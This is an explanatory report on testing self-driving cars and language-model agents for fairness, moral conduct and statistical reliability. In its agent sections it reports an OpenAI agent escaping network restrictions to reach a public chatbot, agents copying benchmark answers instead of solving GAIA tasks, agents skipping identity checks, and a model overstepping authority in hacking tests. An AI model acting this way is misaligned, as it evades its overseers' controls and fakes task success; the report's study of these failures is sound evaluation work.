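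The paper reports two cases. In one, a woman stood on a zebra crossing in front of the car, and a girl stood on the same crossing in the lane to the left. The car started too fast to avoid a collision, for example at 100 km/h. Tang and colleagues describe a "clear trend" in which the car was more likely to hit the girl than the woman. In the other case, a person and a boar were on the crossing, and the car hit the person.

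These cases show that the framework can produce troubling scenes, but the paper doesn't state how many times the team ran either scene or how often the car hit the girl.

The first case also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve age. The woman was directly ahead, and a car that swerves left to avoid an obstacle will hit whoever is standing on the left. Testers could check this by swapping the two pedestrians. If the car hits the girl on the left in 80 of 100 runs and, after the swap, hits the woman in 78, position explains nearly all of the result. If it hits the woman in only 20, the car treats the two differently.

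Small differences in timing can also have a large effect. Tang and colleagues print an example scenario with a male and a female pedestrian, whose starting values appear to include walking speeds of 1.0 and 0.8 metres per second. After three seconds, one would have walked 60 centimetres further than the other, which is about a third of the width of a car and could decide who gets hit.

Requiring identical traces is too strict in any case. In one of Huai and colleagues' simulated scenarios, Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 repetitions. If that is its true rate, the probability that two runs of the same scenario end differently is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. An equality test would therefore report unfair treatment in about a third of the pairs even if the tester changed nothing between runs. A better requirement is that the collision rates for children and adults, each measured over many runs,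 differ by no more than a stated amount.

When testers compare how a car treats child and adult pedestrians, they should keep the starting position and timing equal but let height vary. Children are shorter than adults, so the car's camera may detect them later. If both pedestrians have the same height, the test leaves out a likely cause of the danger to children. Tang and colleagues list height among the protected attributes, which seems right, because children can't help being short and a car has to cope with them as they are.

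Even a well-established difference wouldn't prove that the car gives adults priority, because the driving system may have no information about age and may treat a person and a boar as the same kind of obstacle. The cause matters little to the families of the children the car hits, but the developer needs to know it to decide whether to change the camera, the brakes or the priorities. Tang and colleagues suggest using the failing scenarios to look for the module responsible.

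### Writing rival moral theories as oracles

Instead of looking for principles that everybody shares, testers can write down several moral standards and judge the same trace by each. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose a framework for this. It contains templates for three kinds of moral theory, and testers fill in the details:

- **Duty-based ethics** judges an action by whether it follows moral rules. The oracle gives each action a value and compares the system's last action with the best one available.
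- **Consequence-based ethics** judges by effects. The oracle adds up the weighted effects of the whole sequence of actions on everybody involved, so it also needs a model of the environment.
- **Virtue ethics** judges by character. The oracle compares the system's behaviour with that of an ideal agent, which Akintunde and colleagues call a "robotic saint".

Their example is a car that has to deal with an approaching ambulance. In the duty-based version, blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. The car passes if

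value of the best action − value of its own action ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses.

Suppose the car can let the ambulance through only by damaging another car. The best action is to do so, at −0.5. If the car blocks the ambulance instead, it falls short by −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. In another situation, it can make way only by hitting a person. Now blocking the ambulance is the best action. With no tolerance, the oracle fails the first car for blocking and passes the second for the same action, as Akintunde and colleagues intend. A larger tolerance changes the verdicts:

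| What the car did | Shortfall | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the ambulance to avoid damaging a car | 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Blocked the ambulance to avoid hitting a person | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hit a person to let the ambulance through | 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Some tolerance is reasonable, because the values are only rough. But with ε = 1, a car can run somebody over to make way for an ambulance and still pass the ethics test. Anyone who reports such an oracle's verdict should also report the tolerance and, ideally, the smallest tolerance at which the car would pass.

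The duty-based template gives the same value to blocking an ambulance for two seconds and for two minutes. A consequence-based oracle can score them differently. If each second of delay counts as 0.01 units of harm and a dented car counts as 0.2 (invented figures), blocking the ambulance is better than denting the car for delays of under 20 seconds and worse for longer ones. The tester then has to know how urgently the patient needs treatment, information the car may not have.

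Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three to turn into a test. Akintunde and colleagues suggest learning the ideal driver's behaviour from driving records and using accidents as examples of what to avoid. Such records contain a lot of ordinary driving and probably few examples of ideal conduct. One version of this oracle also requires every behaviour of the car to resemble something the ideal driver does, so a car that found a new and better way to make room for the ambulance could fail the test.

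A follower of duty-based ethics might object to using numbers at all, because if hitting a person is forbidden, it isn't just worth 1.5 less than damaging a car. Akintunde and colleagues allow a simpler scale of forbidden, neutral and obligatory, each one unit apart. With a tolerance below 1, a forbidden action always fails if a neutral one was available.

### Letting stakeholders correct the oracle

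In Akintunde and colleagues' framework, the values a system is tested against can come from laws and policies, or from people affected by the system. A program generates scenarios, runs the system and gives verdicts. Stakeholders then look at a selection of passes and failures and mark those they disagree with. A learning program adjusts the values, and the process repeats until the stakeholders agree with the verdicts, though the system may still be failing many of the tests at that point.

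Different groups can have different oracles. If a car owner values damage to a car at −1.5 instead of −0.5, blocking the ambulance becomes the best action when making way would damage a car. A trace in which the car blocks the ambulance for this reason then passes by the owner's standard but fails by the original one. Akintunde and colleagues want to make such disagreements visible, not resolve them, so that people can discuss particular cases and groups with little influence over a system's design can test it against their own concerns.

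This approach is the most transparent of those described so far, because it states the moral view behind each verdict. But it leaves a regulator or manufacturer with several verdicts and no rule for choosing between them. They could start with the cases in which the car fails under every one of these views.

An oracle that learns from examples still isn't neutral between moral theories. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that any learning system has to look at some features of a situation and ignore others, and that this choice already favours a moral theory. If the program records only injuries and damage, it can't learn that a stakeholder objects to a care robot lying to patients. The framework is also an initial proposal, so we don't yet know whether real stakeholders would agree with the verdicts after a practical number of rounds.

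### People as judges

Testers can also ask people directly instead of using a formula. In 2000, the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, modelled on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A judge reads answers to moral questions from a machine and a human, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

A machine can fail the test by giving better answers than the human, so Allen and his colleagues also described a comparative version. In it, the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

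Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on GPT-4. They asked the model and 68 students in an introductory philosophy course why ten acts were or were not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They paired a highly rated student answer with GPT-4's first answer for each act, showed the pairs to a sample of American adults, and analysed the responses of 286 of them.

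At first, the participants didn't know that a computer had written half of the answers. They rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and intelligent than the students', though not as more compassionate. GPT-4's overall lead was modest, with a median of 1.4 on a scale where 10 means preferring GPT-4 in every pair, but it was enough to pass the comparative test. After learning that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80.1% of the participants identified the computer's answer correctly more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

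This is weak evidence about moral conduct. Half of the ten acts, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, broke only social conventions. The participants also judged explanations of other people's behaviour, and a system that explains well why fraud is wrong may still commit it. Judges in a system-level test should see what the system did.

Style may also have influenced the result. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and 70% of participants named length as a difference. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, displays of emotion and confidence make people see a language model as more human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice. Judges who see only the answers can't easily ignore such cues.

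Imitation is a poor moral standard for other reasons too. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge. The forum discussion *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest* notes that a machine allowed to lie might pass because it is "a skilled psychopath". People also behave badly, so matching the average person is too low a target if a machine could do better.

One proposed alternative is *verification*, in which engineers build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and show in advance that this reasoning leads to acceptable behaviour. Charisi and colleagues think formal verification is possible for the high-level decisions of a system that follows mathematically specified rules, but they note that learned components are hard to certify against any requirement. Verification also doesn't settle the disagreement about what is right, because engineers can verify a system only against a standard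 that somebody has chosen.

Human judges are still useful for finding cases that a formula gets wrong. They work best when several judge each trace without knowing who or what produced it, and the tester reports how often they disagree. The licensed drivers who checked AUTOMT's verdicts agreed only fairly well with one another, even though the cases involved ordinary traffic.

### Engineers don't face clean dilemmas

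The Moral Machine and similar dilemmas assume that the car has exact information about who is in front of it and what will happen if it swerves. Engineers never have this information. They design the system months or years before an accident, and they can't fully predict how a learned system will respond. Braking distance depends on the road surface, a computer that slows down in hot weather may recognise the same scene less well, and a pedestrian may jump to the side just as the car swerves that way. On this view, surveys about dilemmas show what people value, but engineers can't build anything directly from the results.

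This is a good objection to using the Moral Machine to design cars. It is a weaker objection to testing, because a tester doesn't have to predict what the car will do; the simulator records who was there and whom the car hit. Tang and colleagues also argue that unavoidable collisions, though rare, are bound to happen when there are enough vehicles on the road.

Uncertainty makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. Suppose the car's sensors give a 30% probability that the shape ahead is a person and a 60% probability that the shape on the left is one. Going straight on is reasonable. But if the shape ahead turns out to be a person and the one on the left a boar, an oracle that checks only the outcome will report a moral failure, because the car hit a person instead of an animal.

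Testers can distinguish bad priorities from bad information by running the scenario in two ways. In one set of runs, the simulator gives the car the identity and position of every object, as it did when Sun and colleagues tested Apollo. In the other, the car relies on its own sensors. If the car hits the person only when it uses its sensors, the developer should improve the perception system. If it also hits the person when it has perfect information, the problem lies in its priorities or its ability to steer. Testers can make small random changes to positions and speeds in both sets to check whether the result depends on one exact arrangement.

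Most of the moral differences in driving may also lie outside dilemmas. Charisi and colleagues call the choice of whose death to avoid a difficult problem, but not necessarily the most important one. A car affects people's safety all the time through its speed and the room it leaves them. A tester could have it drive past a child and an adult at the kerb a thousand times each and compare how fast and how close it passes. If it regularly leaves the child less room, the tester has evidence of unequal treatment without having to decide whom a car should hit.

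## How much testing does a claim of dependability need?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million. Running a few thousand tests is practical for an emergency brake in a simulator. Measuring the rate of rare events, such as deaths on the road, takes far more testing than anyone can do before a car goes on sale. Other evidence can reduce the number of tests needed if it is strong enough, but no number of tests can show that a system will never break a rule.

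### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an emergency brake fails with probability p each time it encounters a pedestrian. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be so large that a brake with an unacceptable p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

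The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 tests. Running them takes 50 hours at one minute per simulation, or 62 days at 30 minutes, the longest a simulated drive took in Ul Haq and colleagues' study.

The 95% means that a brake with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular brake is good enough, which also depends on what the tester knew about the brake beforehand.

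If the tester allows one failure, the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the number rises from 2,995 to 4,742. The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Someone who aims for 2,995 clean tests and extends the series to 4,742 after a failure gives a bad brake a second chance. A brake with p = 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time.

If the developers repair the fault instead, the result is a different brake and the count starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be.

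### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of actual use, so the tested situations have to follow the *operational profile*, which is how often each situation occurs in use. Suppose a brake fails once in 10,000 encounters by day and once in 500 at night. If 10% of a town's encounters happen at night, the brake fails about once in 3,400 encounters overall. If half happen at night, it fails about once in 950 and misses a target of at most one failure in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

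Nobody has a complete operational profile for an AI system in traffic. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) objects to the claim that a car is safe because it has driven 10 billion simulated miles. Someone would first have to show how the simulated miles correspond to real ones, with their mixture of roads, traffic and weather.

The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand variants of one scenario, each with a slightly different starting speed, give much less information than 3,000 separate encounters. On the road, one event can affect many cars at once, so their responses to it don't count as independent tests. For example, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) cites a news report about Waymo robotaxis that blocked roads during a power cut in San Francisco.

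Field data show such clustering. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 times that self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. If these events were independent and their rate followed a smooth trend, the ratio of actual to expected variation in the monthly counts would be about 1. It was close to 1 for two companies, but 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. Waymo's rate had seemed to fall slightly, but after a correction for the extra variation the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Changes in the routes or the fleet could also cause such variation, so the data don't show that one failure led to another.

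The system must also stay the same during the tests. Cars receive software updates, and a product that contains a language model can change when somebody edits its prompt, documents or tools. Pan and colleagues say that evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid after such a change.

Finally, the test oracle has to recognise every failure. AUTOMT missed about two fifths of the violations that human drivers saw. If an oracle misses that share of failures, 3,000 clean tests can only support a failure rate limit of 1 in 600, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 5,000 clean tests.

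### Nine crashes in 319 tests

Li, Tao and Wotawa tested an emergency brake with combinations of conditions, and 9 of the 319 tests (2.8%) ended in a crash. That percentage isn't the brake's crash rate in traffic, because the team chose the tests to cover combinations regardless of how rare they are on the road.

*Importance sampling* can recover a rate from tests that deliberately include too many dangerous situations. The tester draws scenarios at random from a known distribution and gives each scenario s a weight:

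w(s) = frequency of s in actual use / frequency of s in the tests.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of all tests.

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is difficult, for example because pedestrians approach from both sides behind a braking vehicle. The tester makes half of 1,000 tests difficult, and the car crashes in 50 of the difficult tests and none of the easy ones. The raw crash rate is 5%. Each difficult test has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 crash in 10,000 encounters.

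A single crash among the easy tests would have made this estimate 21 times as high, because each easy test has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, and the crash would have added 2 in 1,000. Five hundred easy tests without a crash rule out only failure rates above about 6 in 1,000. Importance sampling therefore saves work only if the tester has other grounds for believing that easy situations are safe. This is doubtful for AI systems, since all four autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* failed in some situations that were not among the most critical.

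Weighting can't make the 319 tests support a claim of dependability either. They were not a random sample, and most possible scenarios had no chance of selection, so there are no weights to apply. A tester could still use the nine crashes to decide which situations to include more often in a new, random set of tests.

### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

Engineers knew the limits of this kind of testing long before cars used neural networks for vision. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

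Such requirements can be reasonable. Aviation uses a similar limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Even if testers remove faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed faults. According to the curve, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

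Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less.

They also give a simple rule for an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

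t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

Sifakis wants autonomous systems in safety-critical tasks to fail no more than about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Showing this would take 300 million hours of operation without a failure. A system that acts only rarely can take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for their target if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. An emergency brake also acts rarely, but simulating one encounter takes a minute or more.

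### Robotaxis after 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States as about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover it.

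Even that distance is an optimistic estimate, because a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock say that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo has almost driven that distance with passengers. Its published mileage without a human driver in five American areas totals 271 million miles through June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over that distance. Even with none, Waymo's record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. Its main safety figure doesn't show whether there were any, because it combines deaths with serious injuries.

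The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. If the true expected number were 7.75, there would be a 5% chance of seeing 3 or fewer. So the reduction is at least 87% with 95% confidence, provided that the benchmark is right and the crashes are independent. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes, though they could still do badly in some rare and particularly deadly situation.

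The quality of the comparison depends on the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, calculates human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data. It matches vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's crashes come from reports required by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. The paper counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so disputes about blame don't affect the result.

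Minor crashes are hard to compare between Waymo's vehicles and human drivers. Waymo estimates that in 45% of the crashes it had to report, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and it says there is no reliable human benchmark for these. Human drivers probably never report many such bumps to the police. Underreporting has less effect on comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments.

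Another objection is that Waymo analyses its own record, and *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. In the 56.7-million-mile comparison, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, but this figure doesn't show whether children are at greater risk than adults.

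The record also covers many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, a single version would have to stay unchanged for more than 16 months to reach 275 million miles. The total is therefore better evidence about how the company develops and operates its cars than about the current version of the software.

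### Counting what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) considers this unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* does this with very few assumptions. Engineers make only one statement about p, for example that they are 90% confident it is at most 1 in 10,000, rather than saying how likely every possible value is, as ordinary Bayesian inference requires. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution of p that fits the statement.

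If the target is 1 in 1,000, the least favourable case is that p is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just above 1 in 1,000. A good brake then has as little advantage in the tests as the statement allows. Let c be the confidence before testing, a the better value of 1 in 10,000, and θ the target. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the brake meets the target is at least

c(1 − a)ⁿ / [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)ⁿ].

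The number of tests needed to reach 95% falls quickly as c rises:

| Confidence before testing that p ≤ 1 in 10,000 | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The first number is higher than 2,995 because this method gives a probability that the brake itself is good enough and starts from a pessimistic assumption. As the last row shows, the method lets engineers who are confident enough at the start skip testing altogether. This is dangerous because the result is then only as sound as their reasons for being confident.

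Littlewood and Strigini examine what those reasons could be. If a development method has produced n products and all were reliable enough, then someone who knows nothing else should assign a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) to the next one being reliable enough. Eight successes out of eight would justify a confidence of 90%. But showing that each of the eight fails at most once in 10,000 encounters would take about 30,000 tests without a failure for each product. The ninth product also has to resemble the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. It is hard to see how to measure it for two vision networks trained on different data.

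A verified guard or a long record with an earlier version could support some prior confidence, more than high accuracy in component tests could. Engineers can't use the same test runs both to justify that confidence and to raise it. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

A software update weakens the claim but may not invalidate it. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old version meets its target and 90% confident that the update hasn't made it worse. If these judgements are independent, they support 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, confidence in the new version. The engineers also need evidence for the 90%, such as the change being small and repeated tests of everything it could affect. Such evidence is difficult to get for a retrained network, because training can alter its response to any image. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change that is kept as a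 repair, with a version number and new tests.

### Refuting a claim and proving it

Sifakis argues in both papers that tests can refute a safety property of an AI system but never prove it. He uses "safety property" to mean a claim that the system never reaches a bad state, and however many runs go well, other possible runs remain untested. Engineers can often reason about a conventional system using a mathematical model that covers all its runs. Sifakis sees no practical way to do this for neural networks at present, which leaves only testing.

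This is correct for claims about every run, but 2,995 clean tests do support, with 95% confidence, a claim that p is below 1 in 1,000. Sifakis accepts statistical evidence for the effectiveness of vaccines. His 2023 paper also lists it as a possibility for simulated self-driving systems, but with a question mark, because there is no established way to draw a representative sample of driving scenarios.

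The formula 3/p doesn't depend on the number of possible scenarios, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. His 2026 paper therefore goes too far when it says that random testing can't provide sufficient evidence because the number of scenarios is enormous or even infinite. The sample does have to be representative. Robotaxis on public roads get a fairly representative sample of their own streets, but only once people are already sharing those streets with them.

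A proof also leaves some doubt about whether a product is dependable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. The proof itself may contain mistakes.

Sifakis also objects to testing moral and legal conduct, on the grounds that conformity with norms depends on what a system knows and why it acts. To establish that a chatbot is lying, for instance, we have to know that it has the correct information. This is a good point about lying, but many rules concern only behaviour. A car that drives through a red light has broken the rule whether or not it "knew" the rule.

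Statistical testing can't confirm that a system obeys an absolute prohibition, because that would require p to be exactly zero. Suppose a car has stopped at a million red lights without a violation. The 95% upper limit on p is then about 3 in a million. If a fleet of these cars encounters ten million red lights a day, about 30 violations a day would be consistent with the test. Testers can check whether the violation rate stays below a chosen tolerance, but an absolute prohibition doesn't specify one.

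Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't help here. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the car can't run a red light at all. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that violations are possible but so rare that tests would almost never reveal them. The figure therefore stays at 90% however many tests the car passes. To raise it, engineers need a reason why the violation can't happen. A verified guard can provide that reason for a drone that must stay inside its airspace, but a guard against running red lights would usually need to use learned perception too.

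## How are language-model agents tested for reliability and for staying within rules?

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to carry out a task in several steps. Testers measure its reliability by giving it the same task several times, rewording the instructions and making some of its tools fail. They must look at everything it did to check whether it stayed within its rules, because an agent can reach the right result by forbidden means. In tests of models released between 2024 and 2026, accuracy rose a lot and reliability rose somewhat less. The most accurate agents rarely break customer-service rules, but in simulated hacking tasks a newer model overstepped its authority far more often than older ones.

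### The prompt, the tools and the permissions

An airline's customer-service agent, for example, might look up passengers, change bookings and pay refunds. A language model makes the decisions. A prompt states the airline's policy, and the agent's permissions determine what it can do without a human's approval. An ordinary program called a *scaffold* passes messages between the model and the tools. The prompt, permissions, scaffold and tools are all part of the system under test, along with the model, because changing any of them can change what the agent does even when the model stays the same.

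Suppose the airline wants a supervisor to approve every refund above $500. If the refund tool rejects larger refunds without that approval, the agent can't issue them, however badly the model reasons. If the rule appears only in the prompt, an unapproved refund can go through whenever the model disobeys it. Testing the model in an ordinary chat wouldn't show whether either arrangement works.

The scaffold can also cause failures that look like the model's. The scaffold used for Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with test results for 15 agents, failed on every task with an Excel file because of a missing import.

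Pan and colleagues give an example in which no single part seems to be at fault. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but giving it only the authority of an untrusted account. Permissions and independent checks should enforce the limits so the agent can't waive them.

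Such limits need testing together with the agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An agent tested behind a network without gaps could not have done this.

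### Right results by the wrong route

*τ-bench* is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and works with a database, and it succeeds if the database ends in the expected state. This check also tests whether the agent follows part of the company's policy. If a customer demands a refund that the policy forbids, the expected database contains no refund, so an agent that grants one fails.

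A test that checks only the final result can't detect a rule broken along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking number. The caller is the account holder and the agent makes the right change, so nobody is harmed. But a stranger who guessed a booking number could have got a change made in the same way. Only the trace of the agent's messages and tool calls shows that the check was missed.

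The trace can also show that an agent never did the task. *GAIA* is a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. The Princeton team audited its scaffold and found that agents could read a file containing the right answers, and that many had gone straight to a copy of the answers online. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name. An oracle that compares only the final answer would pass an agent that had copied it. The team removed the answers from the file and the name from the paths, and blocked the common websites that host copies.

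Pan and colleagues would go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. This is hard to apply because, as they note, the reasoning a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer. Tool calls are firmer evidence because they show whether the agent ran the identity check.

They also count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a human. This seems right, but a benchmark has to allow for it, because an oracle that requires a changed booking will fail an agent that left the booking alone and called a supervisor.

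### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- **Consistency.** The team ran each task five times and measured whether the agent got the same result, took similar actions in a similar order, and used similar amounts of time and money.
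- **Robustness.** This is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The team made tools fail, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded the instructions.
- **Predictability.** After each task, the agent stated its confidence in its own work on a scale from 0 to 100. The metrics compare this with the actual result.
- **Safety.** A language model read the traces and judged how often the agent had broken a rule and how much harm its errors could do.

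The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. These are four of the 15 agents on the team's website:

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| In the middle | 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
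| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The most accurate agent solves almost five times as many tasks as the least accurate one, but its reliability score is only 0.16 higher. On GAIA, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

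The contrast is real but smaller than it looks from these numbers, because even a very bad agent gets a high reliability score. An agent that fails nearly every task is consistent, and the least accurate agent has the fifth-highest score for getting the same result every time. It is fairer to compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The failure rate drops by about three quarters from the least to the most accurate agent, from 83.3% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability drops by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

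Most of that improvement comes from predictability, and part of it may be accuracy under another name. The team uses the *Brier score*, which here is

1 − average of (confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claims 100% confidence every time scores exactly its accuracy, so it becomes more "predictable" whenever it solves more tasks. The most accurate agent scores 0.81 with an accuracy of 80.0%, hardly better than if it had always claimed to be certain.

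A company that wants humans to check the doubtful cases needs an agent whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. If we pick one of the most accurate agent's successes and one of its failures at random, the success has the higher confidence about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most reliable agent, the figure is 75%. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better at estimating their average success rate, which is useful for planning but doesn't show which cases to check.

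Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Such variety may be welcome in a brainstorming tool, and the researchers would let its developers leave out some of the consistency metrics.

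In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong to expect poor reliability to hold back the use of agents. One is that high accuracy might make reliability unimportant. They think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 customers a day would fail ten of them.

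Another reason is that slow progress may still be fast enough. If the trend they saw at the time continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because going from 99% to 99.9% is probably about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess, though their data come from agents well below 99%.

### Four successes in five runs

For one task, the consistency of the result is

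(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1. If the airline agent handles a booking correctly in four of five runs, the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

If an agent's true success rate on a task is 0.8 and its runs are independent, it has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of succeeding five times in a row and a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Benchmarks report both kinds of figure, calling the first *pass^5* and the second *pass@5*. *Pass@5* is useful when a programmer can try five solutions and keep the one that works, but not when an agent handles a passenger's call to an airline, because the passenger calls only once.

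An agent that solves the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest would have the same average accuracy as the agent in this example. But it would be much easier to use safely, because the airline could find out which tasks it fails and give those to staff.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports results for 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs, and about 60% under the study's most generous scoring. The small difference suggests that it failed mostly on the same tasks each time rather than by chance. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so an independent replication would be welcome.

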